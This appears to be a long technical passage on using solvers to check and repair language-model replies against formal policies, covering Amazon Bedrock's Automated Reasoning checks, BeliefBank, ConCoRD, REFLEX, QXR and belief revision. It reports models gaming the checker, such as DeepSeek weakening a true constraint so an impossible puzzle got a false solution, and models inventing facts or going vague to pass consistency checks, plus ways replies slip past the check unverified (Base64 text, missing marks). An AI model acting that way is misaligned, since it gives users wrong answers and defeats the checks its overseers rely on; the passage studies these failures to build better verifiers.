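Since June 2026, the service can also change a policy automatically until it passes the customer's tests, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). The customer then needs new tests, because a policy fitted to the old ones will pass them even if it is wrong in other cases.

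In Amazon's service, three language models separately translate each reply into logical formulas. The confidence in a premise P and conclusion C is the share of translations that entail P → C without making P impossible. If two models translate a reply as "entry is not allowed" and one as "entry is allowed", these readings get confidences of 2/3 and 1/3. By default, the service requires all three models to agree and otherwise returns "ambiguous". It compares the formulas themselves, whereas LINC takes a vote on the solver's results. Two translations can lead to the same verdict for different reasons, which only comparing the formulas reveals.

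### A park ticket for $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the check with a park's admission policy. Regular admission costs $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that. Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, but any discount comes with a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also pay up to half of their "final admission" with credits, which are worth $1 each, cost $0.60 and come in packs of five. Using credits limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

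A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers that it isn't.

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends before tax | $32.50 | $23.125 in cash + $9 for credits = $32.125 |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

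The senior can get in by buying 15 credits, with six cents to spare. The answer "not enough" is true only if the senior doesn't use credits, so it is consistent with the policy but does not follow from it. The service returns "satisfiable" and describes one situation in which the senior uses credits and gets in, and another in which the senior doesn't use them and can't get in. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer, reasoning that credits could not help because credits reduce the discount. Neither worked out the price with credits.

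The verdict depends on what the park taxes, however. An and colleagues apply the tax to what the visitor spends. If the park taxes the admission fee instead, the fee with 15 credits rises to

$38.125 × 1.1 = $41.9375

The credits cover $15 of this and cost $9, so they save $6 and reduce the total to $35.94. The formal policy limits credits to half of the fee before tax, or $19.06, so the senior can't buy another pack. No purchase brings the total down to $35.40, so the chatbot's "not enough" is now valid. But "final admission" could also mean the fee after tax. Half of that is $20.97, which allows 20 credits and reduces the total to $33.94, so the senior can get in.

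The solver calculates correctly in all three cases, but somebody at the park has to say which one the policy means. The two situations that An and colleagues print do not show which, since finalAdmissionFee is $38.125 in one, which excludes the tax, and $35.75 in the other, which includes it. The service still reports a confidence of 1.0 because the score measures agreement on the translation of the question and answer, not of the policy, where the ambiguity lies.

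### Soundness and recall

To test the service, An and colleagues adapted ConditionalQA, a set of questions about documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They made incorrect answers by removing a condition, reversing a claim or combining conditions that contradict each other. The resulting set has 563 items, with 377 valid answers and 186 others. The researchers ran each item three times, for 1,689 decisions. The service generated all the policies, and nobody corrected them.

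Their main measure is what they call soundness, and they aimed for at least 99%:

soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions

Recall is the share of valid answers that the checker approves. The last column of the table follows from their counts.

| Checker | Soundness | Recall | Wrong approvals / all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 / 179 (5.6%) |
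| The same, two of three agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 14 / 205 (6.8%) |
| The same, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 / 344 (7.8%) |
| LINC | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1 / 76 (1.3%) |
| Logic-LM | 98.0% | 18.6% | 33 / 243 (13.6%) |
| Model as judge, all three votes agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 / 396 (7.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 49 / 671 (7.3%) |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers | 93.0% | 86.3% | 118 / 1,094 (10.8%) |

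Soundness counts wrong approvals against all decisions, including the ones where the checker approved nothing, so a soundness of 99.4% does not mean that 99.4% of approvals are right. Of the 179 answers that the service approved, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. A checker that never approves anything has a soundness of 100%, and one that approved only 16 answers, all of them wrong, would still reach 99%. An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can score well on this measure by abstaining, and they report recall for this reason.

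They prefer this measure to the share of approvals that are right because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often a request will end in a wrong approval. A member who sees a reply marked "valid" wants to know instead how likely that reply is to be wrong, which depends on how often the chatbot makes mistakes. If the checker performed as it did in the test but only a tenth of the chatbot's answers were wrong, about 1.3% of approvals would be wrong. If half of the answers were wrong, about 11% of approvals would be.

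The solver's advantage over the model judge is also smaller than the soundness figures suggest. If an operator used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking and threw away 73% of its approvals at random, an average of 166 right approvals and 13 wrong ones would remain, for a soundness of 99.2% and a recall of 14.7%. That is nearly what the solver achieved with three translations. The difference between the solver's 10 errors and these 13 is too small to mean much, particularly since three runs on the same item are not independent. Unlike random rejection, the solver does provide a list of the rules behind each verdict.

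LINC made only one wrong approval, but it failed to produce a verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases, compared with 5 for Amazon's service. Both are more cautious than the judges, for different reasons. Amazon's service can nearly always translate a reply but often rejects the translation as unreliable.

Requiring three matching translations instead of using one removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 right ones. That is a large loss, about nine right approvals for each wrong one, and 10 errors still remained. Some of these may come from misreadings that all three models shared, and others from mistakes in the policies, which more translations of the reply cannot correct.

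Another solver-backed checker has the same trade-off. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling have a model write small examples to test the formula for each constraint in a puzzle. If Stacy may not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs, the formula should allow an example in which Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions, and forbid one in which both repair televisions. A formula that mistakenly uses "some type" instead of "every type" would allow the second example. With GPT-4, the system answered 71.3% of the AR-LSAT law school admission questions correctly but could verify its answers to only 21.7% of the questions. Of the verified answers, 94% matched the answer key, and all of them did after Raza and Milic-Frayling corrected errors in the key. On ProofWriter's simpler questions,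 the system could verify 75.2%.

The judges in Amazon's comparison date from 2025. Newer models should do better as judges and as translators, but they still have trouble with complicated policies. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten frontier models and five specialized guard models on applying safety policies supplied as text, and found them far from reliable when rules depended on one another. An and colleagues also point out that the wrong answers in Amazon's test may differ from those chatbots give in practice, because the test's wrong answers were generated mechanically.

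### Correcting the policy

Human correction improved results in a small case study on Ryanair's refund policy. An and colleagues compared the service's first version of the rules with one that people had spent several hours revising. The test had 44 valid answers and 18 others.

| Rules | Valid answers approved | Wrong approvals | Recall | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 11 of 44 | 2 of 18 | 25.0% | 96.8% |
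| After correction | 20 of 44 | 0 of 18 | 45.5% | 100% |

One of the errors was a missed exception. The policy begins by saying that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they didn't travel, and later lists circumstances in which they do. The service had turned both statements into rules without exceptions:

flight operated ∧ passenger did not travel → no refund

passenger was denied boarding → refund

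The check then returned a verdict of impossible for a correct answer about a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated, because no situation satisfies both rules. The verdict identified the two rules, so a person could repair them. The library's rules for staff and for overdue books had the same fault, and here a single test question was enough to find it.

Other problems needed a decision about what the airline meant. The policy offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but does not make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it. It also covers a death before the day of travel but does not specify whether a death on that day is covered.

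The test is too small to establish that the corrected rules are safe. A checker that approves 15% of wrong answers would still have about a one in twenty chance of approving none of the 18 in the test. Only about a third of the test questions were new to the people revising the rules, so part of the gain may come from fitting the rules to the rest. With the corrected rules, the checker still approved fewer than half of the valid answers.

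### Rewriting rejected answers

*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) calls the low recall a significant pitfall, since many valid answers will have to wait for human review. An and colleagues respond that a refusal is a deferral, not a failure, because the system can revise the answer or pass it to an employee. Their argument is strongest where a wrong approval is expensive, such as when the answer offers a loan at 0% interest. It assumes that somebody has time to review the deferred answers. In the benchmark, the service withheld approval from 89% of the answers, so an employee who checked all of those would save little time.

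Much therefore depends on revision. When the service rejects an answer, it gives the language model the reasons, the model writes a new answer, and the service checks that one. This is safer than retranslating the same answer until it passes, because revision changes the text the member will read, not just its translation. For the senior at the park, the two situations show that the outcome depends on credits, so the model can rewrite "not enough" as "not enough unless you buy 15 credits".

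An and colleagues tried this on answers about the policies of six businesses, after people had corrected the formal rules. Three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. Revision succeeded within five rounds more often for some original verdicts than for others.

| Original verdict | Became valid within five rounds |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% |
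| Untranslatable | 40.0% |
| Ambiguous | 24.6% |
| Impossible | 0% |

A model can usually add a missing condition or reverse a wrong claim. It succeeds less often when the problem is in the policy's vocabulary, because it can change only the answer. In those cases, An and colleagues found it more effective to add a missing variable or separate two that overlap.

The 46% comes from the service's own check of the revised answers, so it doesn't establish how many of them were right. On the ConditionalQA material, where nobody had corrected the rules, the share of valid answers rose from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% after ten. An and colleagues then had a model judge assess the final answers. The service approved an answer that the judge rejected in 10.1% of all cases, or about 43% of the service's approvals. The judge also makes mistakes, so many of those answers may have been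 right.

Human labels are available for 14 questions that the documents cannot answer. After ten rounds, the service had approved an answer to one of them. The three-vote model judge, revising answers with its own feedback, had approved answers to nine, and three methods that were more lenient had approved answers to all 14. So repeated revision rarely led the solver to approve an answer it should have rejected, at least on these few questions.

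Revision can also make an answer valid by making it less useful. "Ben may borrow" is only satisfiable. Suppose the library adds a rule that members with no overdue books and no suspended card may borrow. The model could then revise its answer to "Ben may borrow if he has no overdue books and his card isn't suspended", which is valid but repeats the rule and doesn't tell Ben whether he may borrow. The system should look up his loans before it accepts such an answer.

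In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) used Amazon's service to write formal accounting rules, which they put in the prompt of a financial agent. This raised the share of factually correct answers by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%. They ran no check on the finished answers, so the remaining wrong answers were not flagged.

### Delays and unchecked replies

Checking one answer takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, mainly because three models translate it. An answer revised three times needs four checks, which take about 20 to 60 seconds in total, plus the time to write each new version. The member sees nothing in the meantime, because the service can only check complete replies. AWS says in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* that the delay grows with the number of variables in the policy. Exponents and other non-linear arithmetic can cause a time-out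 or a "too complex" verdict. More computing time won't always help, since no program can decide every formula that multiplies unknown whole numbers.

The service only reports its findings and never blocks a reply, so the application has to decide what to do after a time-out or any other verdict. In the revision loop that AWS suggests, the application sends the best available reply with a warning after the maximum number of attempts. This is reasonable for a question about opening hours, but if the reply commits the library to something, the application should withhold it.

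A valid verdict covers only the claims that the service could translate. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether it is genuine, the claim may come out as valid. The service will probably list the word "fake" among the untranslated parts, but the application has to check that list. AWS's sample code for combining verdicts ranks "untranslatable" as less serious than "valid", which makes the gap easy to miss. If a chatbot writes "Ana may not borrow today, but the branch in the next town will lend her the atlas" and the policy has no variable for the other branch, that code counts the whole reply as valid.

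The solver also accepts premises unless they contradict the store. If Ben says he has paid his fine and the store has no record of whether he has, the reply "You've paid your fine, so you may borrow" can be valid even if he never paid. A valid conclusion also doesn't show that the chatbot reached it by sound reasoning. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by translating each step of a model's written reasoning and checking the steps as well as the answer.

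Some replies go unchecked. The service works only in English, and if part of a submission is in an encoding such as Base64, it may not evaluate any of the text. Two of the three ways of calling the service also require the developer to mark the text to be checked. If the marks are missing, the request succeeds without an error and the reply goes out unchecked. The only sign is that the automatedReasoningPolicyUnits counter in the response is zero, so the application should test that counter before treating a reply as checked.

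## Resolving a contradiction

When a reply contradicts the store, the system can let a solver choose which statements to reject, return the conflict to the model, or keep the contradiction but stop it from affecting other answers. The formulas alone don't show which statement is wrong, so the result depends on what else guides the choice.

### Letting a solver choose

BeliefBank, the 2021 system mentioned earlier, leaves the choice to a weighted MaxSAT solver. Kassner and colleagues asked Macaw, a question-answering model, thousands of yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants. The system stored each answer as a sentence with a label (true or false) and a weight w_i between 0 and 1, which came from the model's confidence. Each rule j also had a weight, v_j. The solver then chose the labels that minimized

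λ Σ_i w_i f_i + Σ_j v_j b_j

Here f_i is 1 if the solver flips answer i and 0 otherwise, and b_j is 1 if the chosen labels break rule j and 0 otherwise. The factor λ sets the weight of the model's confidence relative to the rules. Kassner and colleagues tuned λ on facts about seven other entities.

The model answered, for example, that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose these answers have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and λ is 1. Two rules, each with a weight of 1, state that every tree is a plant and that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate.

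| Answers the solver flips | Cost of flipping | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| vertebrate | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| plant | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| plant and tree | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |

Flipping "vertebrate" carries the smallest penalty, so the solver labels "a pine is a vertebrate" false. The answer about trees also makes the answer about plants harder to reject. Even if "plant" had a weight of only 0.1, rejecting it would carry a penalty of at least 0.9, because the solver would also have to reject "tree" or break a rule.

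False answers can keep each other from being rejected in the same way. Suppose the model also answers, with a weight of 0.6, that a pine has a backbone, and another rule of weight 1 classifies everything with a backbone as a vertebrate. Rejecting both false answers now carries a penalty of 1.3, while breaking the rule that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate still carries a penalty of 1.0. The solver therefore keeps all four answers and leaves the contradiction in the store.

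Before asking each new question, BeliefBank also adds three stored answers about the same animal or plant to the prompt. Macaw wrongly answered that a swallow has gills, but gave the right answer when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. Kassner and colleagues tried choosing the three answers at random and choosing those that would conflict most with a possible reply.

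| Method | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| model alone | 69.3 | 72.5% |
| feedback, random answers | 77.8 | 72.3% |
| feedback, most relevant answers | 79.5 | 81.0% |
| solver alone | 85.8 | 96.0% |

F1 falls when the system accepts false statements or misses true ones. Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the answers obey. Random feedback raised accuracy by 8.5 points without making the answers more consistent. Combining the solver with relevant feedback raised F1 slightly further, to 86.6.

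Feedback can also spread mistakes. After the system stored the wrong answer "a poodle is not a mammal", the model changed its correct answer that a poodle is a dog. Correcting mistakes early improved other answers. When a person corrected an average of six wrong entries after the first tenth of the questions, final F1 and consistency each rose by two points, excluding the corrected entries.

The gain in accuracy depends heavily on the test. Macaw answered "yes" to about 98% of the true facts, but only about 54% of its "yes" answers were right. For example, it answered "yes" to the claim that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules about what cannot be true together are well suited to removing such false "yes" answers, and would probably help less with a model that answers "no" too often.

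Kassner and colleagues also supplied the 2,612 rules, which they took from existing databases of concepts. People labelled only the facts that no other fact implied, and the researchers inferred many of the remaining labels using the same rules they gave the solver. The test therefore partly measures agreement with the rules. If a rule wrongly implied that penguins fly, the same error would appear in both the solver's output and the answer key.

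The solver sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one. For example, the model answered that a rat is not a cat, but also that rats have tails and catch mice. BeliefBank contains rules such as "a cat has a tail", and weaker rules in the other direction, such as "anything with a tail is a dog, or a cat, or …". Several weak rules together outweighed the model's answer and a strong constraint against a rat being a feline, so the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat". Suppose the correct answer has a weight of 0.9, and three rules with weights of 0.4 each are violated unless a rat is a cat. The solver flips the answer because the rules' combined weight is 1.2, although no single rule outweighs the answer.

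### Where the rules come from

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaced the supplied rules with estimates from a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. The paper's system, ConCoRD, discards low-confidence predictions. If a language model gives Tbilisi as the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan, the inference model can detect the contradiction, and the solver can then change the answer about Afghanistan to the language model's second choice, Kabul.

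Mitchell and colleagues tested two sizes of Macaw on the BeliefBank data. In the table, both measures are percentages.

| Model | Rules | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | none | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| Macaw-Large | supplied | 86.2 | 93.4 |
| Macaw-Large | estimated | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| Macaw-3B | none | 85.5 | 87.1 |
| Macaw-3B | supplied | 90.5 | 93.6 |
| Macaw-3B | estimated | 93.1 | 94.7 |

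The estimated rules produced more accurate answers than the supplied ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that filtering out doubtful relations may work better than rigidly following a fixed list. The result also suggests that the circular labels don't explain the whole gain in accuracy, since ConCoRD did not use the supplied rules. These scores can't be compared with those in the BeliefBank paper, because the model started from a much higher F1 in this test.

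ConCoRD had to correct for a problem like the one with the rat. If a statement entails many others and the model wrongly rejects a few of them, each rejection adds a penalty for keeping the original statement, so the solver may drop it even if it is true. ConCoRD counteracts this by giving extra credit when a statement and its consequence are both true, which improved the results on every task.

Similar checks still help more recent models. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tested a repair method based on natural language inference on 17 models, using sets of logically related questions. The share of consistent sets rose by 6.6 percentage points on average and by up to 19.7, while accuracy on individual questions rose by 2.8 points. Even the best model was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets before repair, so no model can have exceeded about two-thirds afterward.

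In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) had the model supply the rules as well. For each possible answer to a question, their system, REFLEX, prompts the model to generate statements that would together imply it. REFLEX then queries the model on whether each statement is true and whether the implication holds, and repeats the process for the new statements. It also adds the negation of every statement. The resulting graph averages more than 350 nodes per question, and REFLEX converts it into a MaxSAT problem.

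In one example, the model answers that giraffes and spiders both give live birth, and it is more confident about spiders. But it also accepts that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. These two statements support the giraffe answer, so the solver rejects the spider answer.

| Test | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
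| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

REFLEX removed most of the inconsistency without making the answers noticeably more accurate. It was tested on multiple-choice questions that were harder than BeliefBank's, so the supplied rules are not the only difference between the two tests. Still, a model that fills its own graph can give mistaken statements strong support.

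The researchers examined 50 questions that REFLEX answered incorrectly. In about 30% of cases the graph lacked a necessary rule, and in about 30% the solver failed to correct a false belief. One question asked which kind of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model correctly rejected river deltas, but it firmly accepted that a river delta is a reservoir and that a reservoir can always provide fresh water. The solver therefore reversed the correct rejection, and the final graph gave a consistent explanation for the wrong answer.

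Like ConCoRD, REFLEX doesn't prevent contradictions between separate calls, because it builds a new graph for each question. Kassner and colleagues suggest keeping one graph across questions as future work.

### Finding the smallest repair

ConCoRD compares statements two at a time, so it can miss contradictions that involve three or more. For example, it can miss the clash between the lending rule and the chatbot's two answers about Ana, because any two of the three can be true together. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that there are arbitrarily large sets of claims in which every pair is consistent but the whole set isn't. Splitting a large set in half and checking each half can also miss a contradiction, because it may depend on claims from both halves.

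Their system, QXR, works directly with ordinary sentences. A language model judges whether a group of claims is consistent, and a search procedure uses these judgements to find minimal unsatisfiable cores, which are cores that become consistent if any one claim is removed. To restore consistency, a set R of deleted claims must include at least one claim from every such core U:

R ∩ U ≠ ∅ for every minimal core U

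Finding the smallest such set can take too long, so QXR uses a fast approximation. He and colleagues report that QXR keeps substantially more valid claims than a model does when asked to judge the whole collection at once. QXR avoids translation, but the model can be wrong about whether a group of claims is consistent.

The smallest repair can be wrong. Suppose the library also has a rule that nobody with an overdue book may reserve another, and the chatbot has wrongly told Ana that she may borrow and that she may reserve. The policy rules are fixed. Each wrong answer now produces its own core, and overdue(ana) belongs to both. Deleting that one true entry would resolve both contradictions, but the correct repair is to delete the two wrong answers. MaxSAT would also delete overdue(ana) if it had a weight of 0.9 and the two answers had weights of 0.6 each, because 0.9 is less than their combined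 weight of 1.2.

*Certified Coherent Reasoning for LLMs via Weighted MaxSAT and Belief-Revision Geometry* proposes a measure of how far a repair departs from the model's own preferences. It calls the loss in log-preference the "coherence gap". If the model's preferences for the pine are probabilities, and it gives "vertebrate" a probability of 0.7, switching to "not a vertebrate" gives up

ln 0.7 − ln 0.3 ≈ 0.85

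The method also produces a certificate that a separate program can use to confirm that the selected answers obey the rules. A large gap could alert a person to a repair that overrides answers the model gave with high confidence. But a small gap shows only that the repaired answers stay close to the model's original ones, which may be wrong.

### Returning the conflict to the model

The system can instead send the model the conflicting statements and have it write another answer. For Ana, the message would contain overdue(ana), the lending rule and the new claim may_borrow(ana). Without the core, the system could tell the model only that its reply contradicts something in a store of hundreds of entries.

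Deletion filtering is a simple way to find this core. Suppose the store also contains the library's opening hours. The program removes them and tests the remaining formulas. These are still unsatisfiable, so it leaves the opening hours out. It then removes overdue(ana). The remaining formulas are now satisfiable, so it puts overdue(ana) back. The same happens with the rule and the new claim, so these three formulas form the core. With 500 irrelevant entries, deletion filtering needs 503 tests. QuickXplain, the search procedure in QXR, needs a number of tests proportional to k log n to find a core of k formulas among n. In this example, that is about 27 tests, up to a constant factor.

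*LogicVault*, a system from 2026, applies this kind of repair to a store that lasts across questions. It translates each response into first-order logic, and the solver Z3 checks it against all earlier commitments. If they clash, the system returns a minimal core to the model. A separate module uses belief revision theory to handle real changes in the world. On 500 scenarios in five subject areas, *LogicVault* reduced contradictions across questions by 78%, averaged over six models. It also improved accuracy on three sets of individual logic questions. Salla and colleagues also use cores to repair answers, on a benchmark of case files that a later section covers.

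A fall in contradictions doesn't show how the model achieved it. Suppose the system rejects "Ana may borrow today". The solver could then accept any of these replies:

| Revised reply | Why it passes | What happened to the error |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana may not borrow today" | the store entails it | the model corrected it |
| "Ana might be able to borrow" | it rules nothing out | the model made it vague |
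| "Ana returned the atlas this morning, so she may borrow" | the system treats the return as a real change | the model invented a fact to support it |
| "Please ask at the desk" | it makes no claim to check | the model withheld an answer |

All four would reduce contradictions, but only the first gives Ana a correct answer. Invented facts are the most dangerous because they can enter the store and lead to further errors. The system can prevent this by letting only the loan register, not the model, change loan records.

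*SymStep* (2026) describes the same weakness in a checker for logic puzzles. The checker keeps a list of the values still possible for each person and accepts any deduction consistent with that list. If the clues leave open whether Alice has red or blue, the model can declare without any reason that she has red. The checker will accept this and may later reject the correct deduction that she has blue. Accepting only deductions that the clues entail would prevent this, although a chatbot under that rule could give far fewer answers.

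Vague and withheld answers call for another test. Mohammad and Hasan, in *Coherence Under Commitment*, point out that a model can appear perfectly coherent by refusing to commit itself. They query the model about both a claim φ and its negation, and define a commitment score

c(φ) = p(φ) + p(¬φ)

A model that accepts neither the claim nor its negation has a score near zero. If the scores fall after repair, some of the contradictions have probably become refusals.

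### When the model weakens a true constraint

*From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) shows that the wording of the feedback can strongly affect the model's response. In its experiment, two open models translated 77 puzzles, such as seating plans and timetables, into answer set programs. Fourteen of the puzzles had no solution. When a program was unsatisfiable, the system returned either the solver's bare error message or a minimal core. The model could revise its program up to three times.

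DeepSeek-V3.2 produced false solutions to 11 of the 14 impossible problems when given the bare message, but to only one when given the core. It produced none when it answered without a solver, so the bare message made it less reliable than having no solver. The other model, Gemma 4 31B, produced no false solutions with either kind of feedback.

One of the impossible problems is to color four points with three colors so that connected points differ, when every point is connected to every other. When told only that there was no solution, DeepSeek weakened its constraint on connected points. The solver then found a coloring in which two connected points had the same color, and the system presented it as the answer. When given the core, the model left the constraint unchanged, and the system correctly reported that the problem has no solution.

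The core may not account for all of the improvement. The message with the core also tells the model to leave the program unchanged if the problem is truly impossible, an option the bare message does not give. Sarkar nevertheless presents the amount of information as the only difference between the two messages. In the coloring problem, the core was a single coloring constraint, so naming it probably gave the model little information. Testing the instruction without the core would show how much each contributes.

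In other cases, weakening a constraint is the correct repair. Gemma's first program for a roster of six workers over five days was unsatisfiable, and the core contained the staffing requirement for the last day and the limits on how much each worker could work. Gemma found that its staffing requirement was stricter than the text, relaxed it, and obtained a valid roster. This repair and DeepSeek's both make an unsatisfiable program satisfiable, so the solver cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires comparing the changed constraint with the original text.

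Core-guided repair also improved overall accuracy only slightly. Gemma handled 84.4% of the problems correctly without repair, 88.3% with the bare message and 89.6% with the core. It scored 98.7% when it reasoned in prose without a solver. Most of the gap between the prose and solver results came from rosters, where Gemma often failed to encode limits that involve counting. If the model leaves out a constraint, the program usually remains satisfiable, so no conflict triggers a repair.

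For the library, these results favor preventing the model from changing the policy or the register. The model may rewrite its reply or point out an entry that seems wrong, but changing that entry should require the same evidence as admitting a new one. The message should also let the model report that it cannot resolve the conflict. Amazon's service avoids DeepSeek's mistake by letting the model revise only its answer, although the model can still make that answer vague.

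### Containing the contradiction

The library may not know at once whether the register or a librarian's note is right. Leaving both claims in the store is unsafe because a contradictory store entails every claim in classical logic. Suppose it contains "Ana may borrow" and "Ana may not borrow". The first claim implies "Ana may borrow or Ben owes €900", since an "or" statement needs only one true part. But the second claim rules out "Ana may borrow", so it must be true that Ben owes €900.

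Paraconsistent logics block this derivation. In a logic that allows a statement to be both true and false, "Ana may borrow" can have both values while "Ben owes €900" is only false. The "or" statement is then true because of its first part. That part is also false, but this no longer forces the second part to be true, so the contradiction about Ana does not prove that Ben owes €900.

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) use such a logic with a language model as a source of facts. For each atom, they ask the model separately whether it can verify the claim and whether it can refute it. They decide each result by majority vote over repeated samples, and the two results form a pair ⟨u, v⟩.

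| Verified | Refuted | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | the model supports the claim |
| no | yes | the model rejects the claim |
| yes | yes | a "glut": the model does both |
| no | no | a "gap": the model does neither |

The logic combines these pairs by fixed rules. Negation swaps the two values, and a statement with "and" is verified only if both parts are, but refuted if either part is:

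¬⟨u, v⟩ = ⟨v, u⟩

⟨u₁, v₁⟩ ∧ ⟨u₂, v₂⟩ = ⟨u₁ ∧ u₂, v₁ ∨ v₂⟩

A glut therefore stays a glut when negated. Allen and colleagues prove that using a model in this way preserves the logic's soundness and completeness as long as the model's verdict on each atom stays the same, which the system ensures by storing every verdict. The proof covers the inferences but doesn't show that the verdicts are correct.

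Allen and colleagues tested the two-question method on 400 items from each of two sets of factual questions. The system gave a verdict only if the model verified or refuted the claim, but not both.

| Questions | Models | F1, one question | F1, two questions | Share answered with two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | larger | 0.633 | 0.699 | 58.9% |
| GPQA | smaller | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50.4% |
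| SimpleQA | larger | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58.4% |
| SimpleQA | smaller | 0.570 | 0.624 | 49.9% |

The two-question method's F1 scores cover only the items on which the system gave a verdict, whereas the one-question method had to answer every item. The one-question method might also have scored higher if it could have skipped the 40% to 50% of items on which it was least certain, so the results don't show that asking two questions is better than using an ordinary confidence threshold. The second question also doubled the number of tokens and made evaluation take nearly three times as long.

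A glut doesn't always mean that the evidence conflicts. In one test on SimpleQA, GPT models produced gluts on 59.0% of questions and almost no gaps, while Claude models produced gluts on 19.6% and gaps on 30.4%. The questions were the same, so much of the difference must come from how readily each model verifies or refutes a claim. The test used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and other models of that period, and newer ones may behave differently.

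In a larger example, Allen and colleagues wrote a knowledge base about medicines with 200 facts and 28 rules, some deliberately wrong. One false rule classified all benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, as non-addictive. From the rules and facts, the system derived 712 further statements and had GPT-4o judge each one. It found 92 conflicts between the derived statements and the model's verdicts, including one for each of the 25 opioids that another false rule had classified as non-addictive. The paraconsistent system contained the conflicts, so the correct conclusion that ibuprofen relieves pain remained usable.

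The conflicts led back to the faulty rules because GPT-4o was right about the relevant medicine. If it had made the same mistake as a faulty rule, the system would have found no conflict. The system would also have reported the same kind of conflict if GPT-4o had been wrong about a correct rule. Checking the 712 statements took 4,272 model calls and nearly eight minutes, while deriving them took a few milliseconds.

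Allen and colleagues regard gluts as legitimate states that need no repair. This view suits a system for finding faults in a knowledge base, but a library eventually has to decide whether to lend Ana a book. Until someone checks the shelf for the atlas, the chatbot can tell Ana that the records disagree and still answer Ben's questions normally.

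## Updating the store when facts or rules change

Suppose someone checks the shelf and finds the atlas. The library now has to change the store, and the right change depends on why the store doesn't match the shelf.

### Three changes that look the same to a solver

The store contains overdue(ana) and the lending rule, and the chatbot told Ana on 3 March that she may not borrow. In each case below, the correct answer is now that she may borrow, and the solver returns the same unsatisfiable core.

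| What happened | Edit to the store | Was the refusal on 3 March right? |
|---|---|---|
| The model erred: it attached Anna's late book to Ana | withdraw overdue(ana) for the whole period | no, and the chatbot should correct what it told Ana |
| The world changed: Ana returned the atlas on 5 March | end overdue(ana) on 5 March | yes |
| The rule changed: from 1 April, one overdue book no longer blocks a loan | keep overdue(ana), end the old rule on 31 March and add the new one | yes, unless the change is retroactive |

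The wrong edit can leave the store consistent but false. If the system erases overdue(ana) when Ana returns the atlas, the library can no longer explain the refusal or work out what she owes for the late days. If the system treats the model's error as a return, the store keeps a false record of a late book, and the library may ask Ana to pay for it.

*On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) uses "revision" for new information about an unchanged world and "update" for a change in the world itself. The same sentence can have opposite consequences in the two cases. Suppose the store records that exactly one of the library's two copies of the atlas is on the shelf, and a clerk reports that copy 1 is there. If copy 1 was there all along, copy 2 must be out. But if Ana has just brought copy 1 back, copy 1 was the missing one, and copy 2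 should still be on the shelf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives a similar example and describes Katsuno and Mendelzon's remedy of attaching a time to each sentence. Recording when each fact held makes it possible to distinguish the two cases.

Researchers agree less on how to carry out an update. Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed a set of postulates for it, but *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) found that their notion of update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi compared ten update methods with the postulates and found that most of the methods violate most of the postulates. They argue that all but one of the violated postulates are undesirable.

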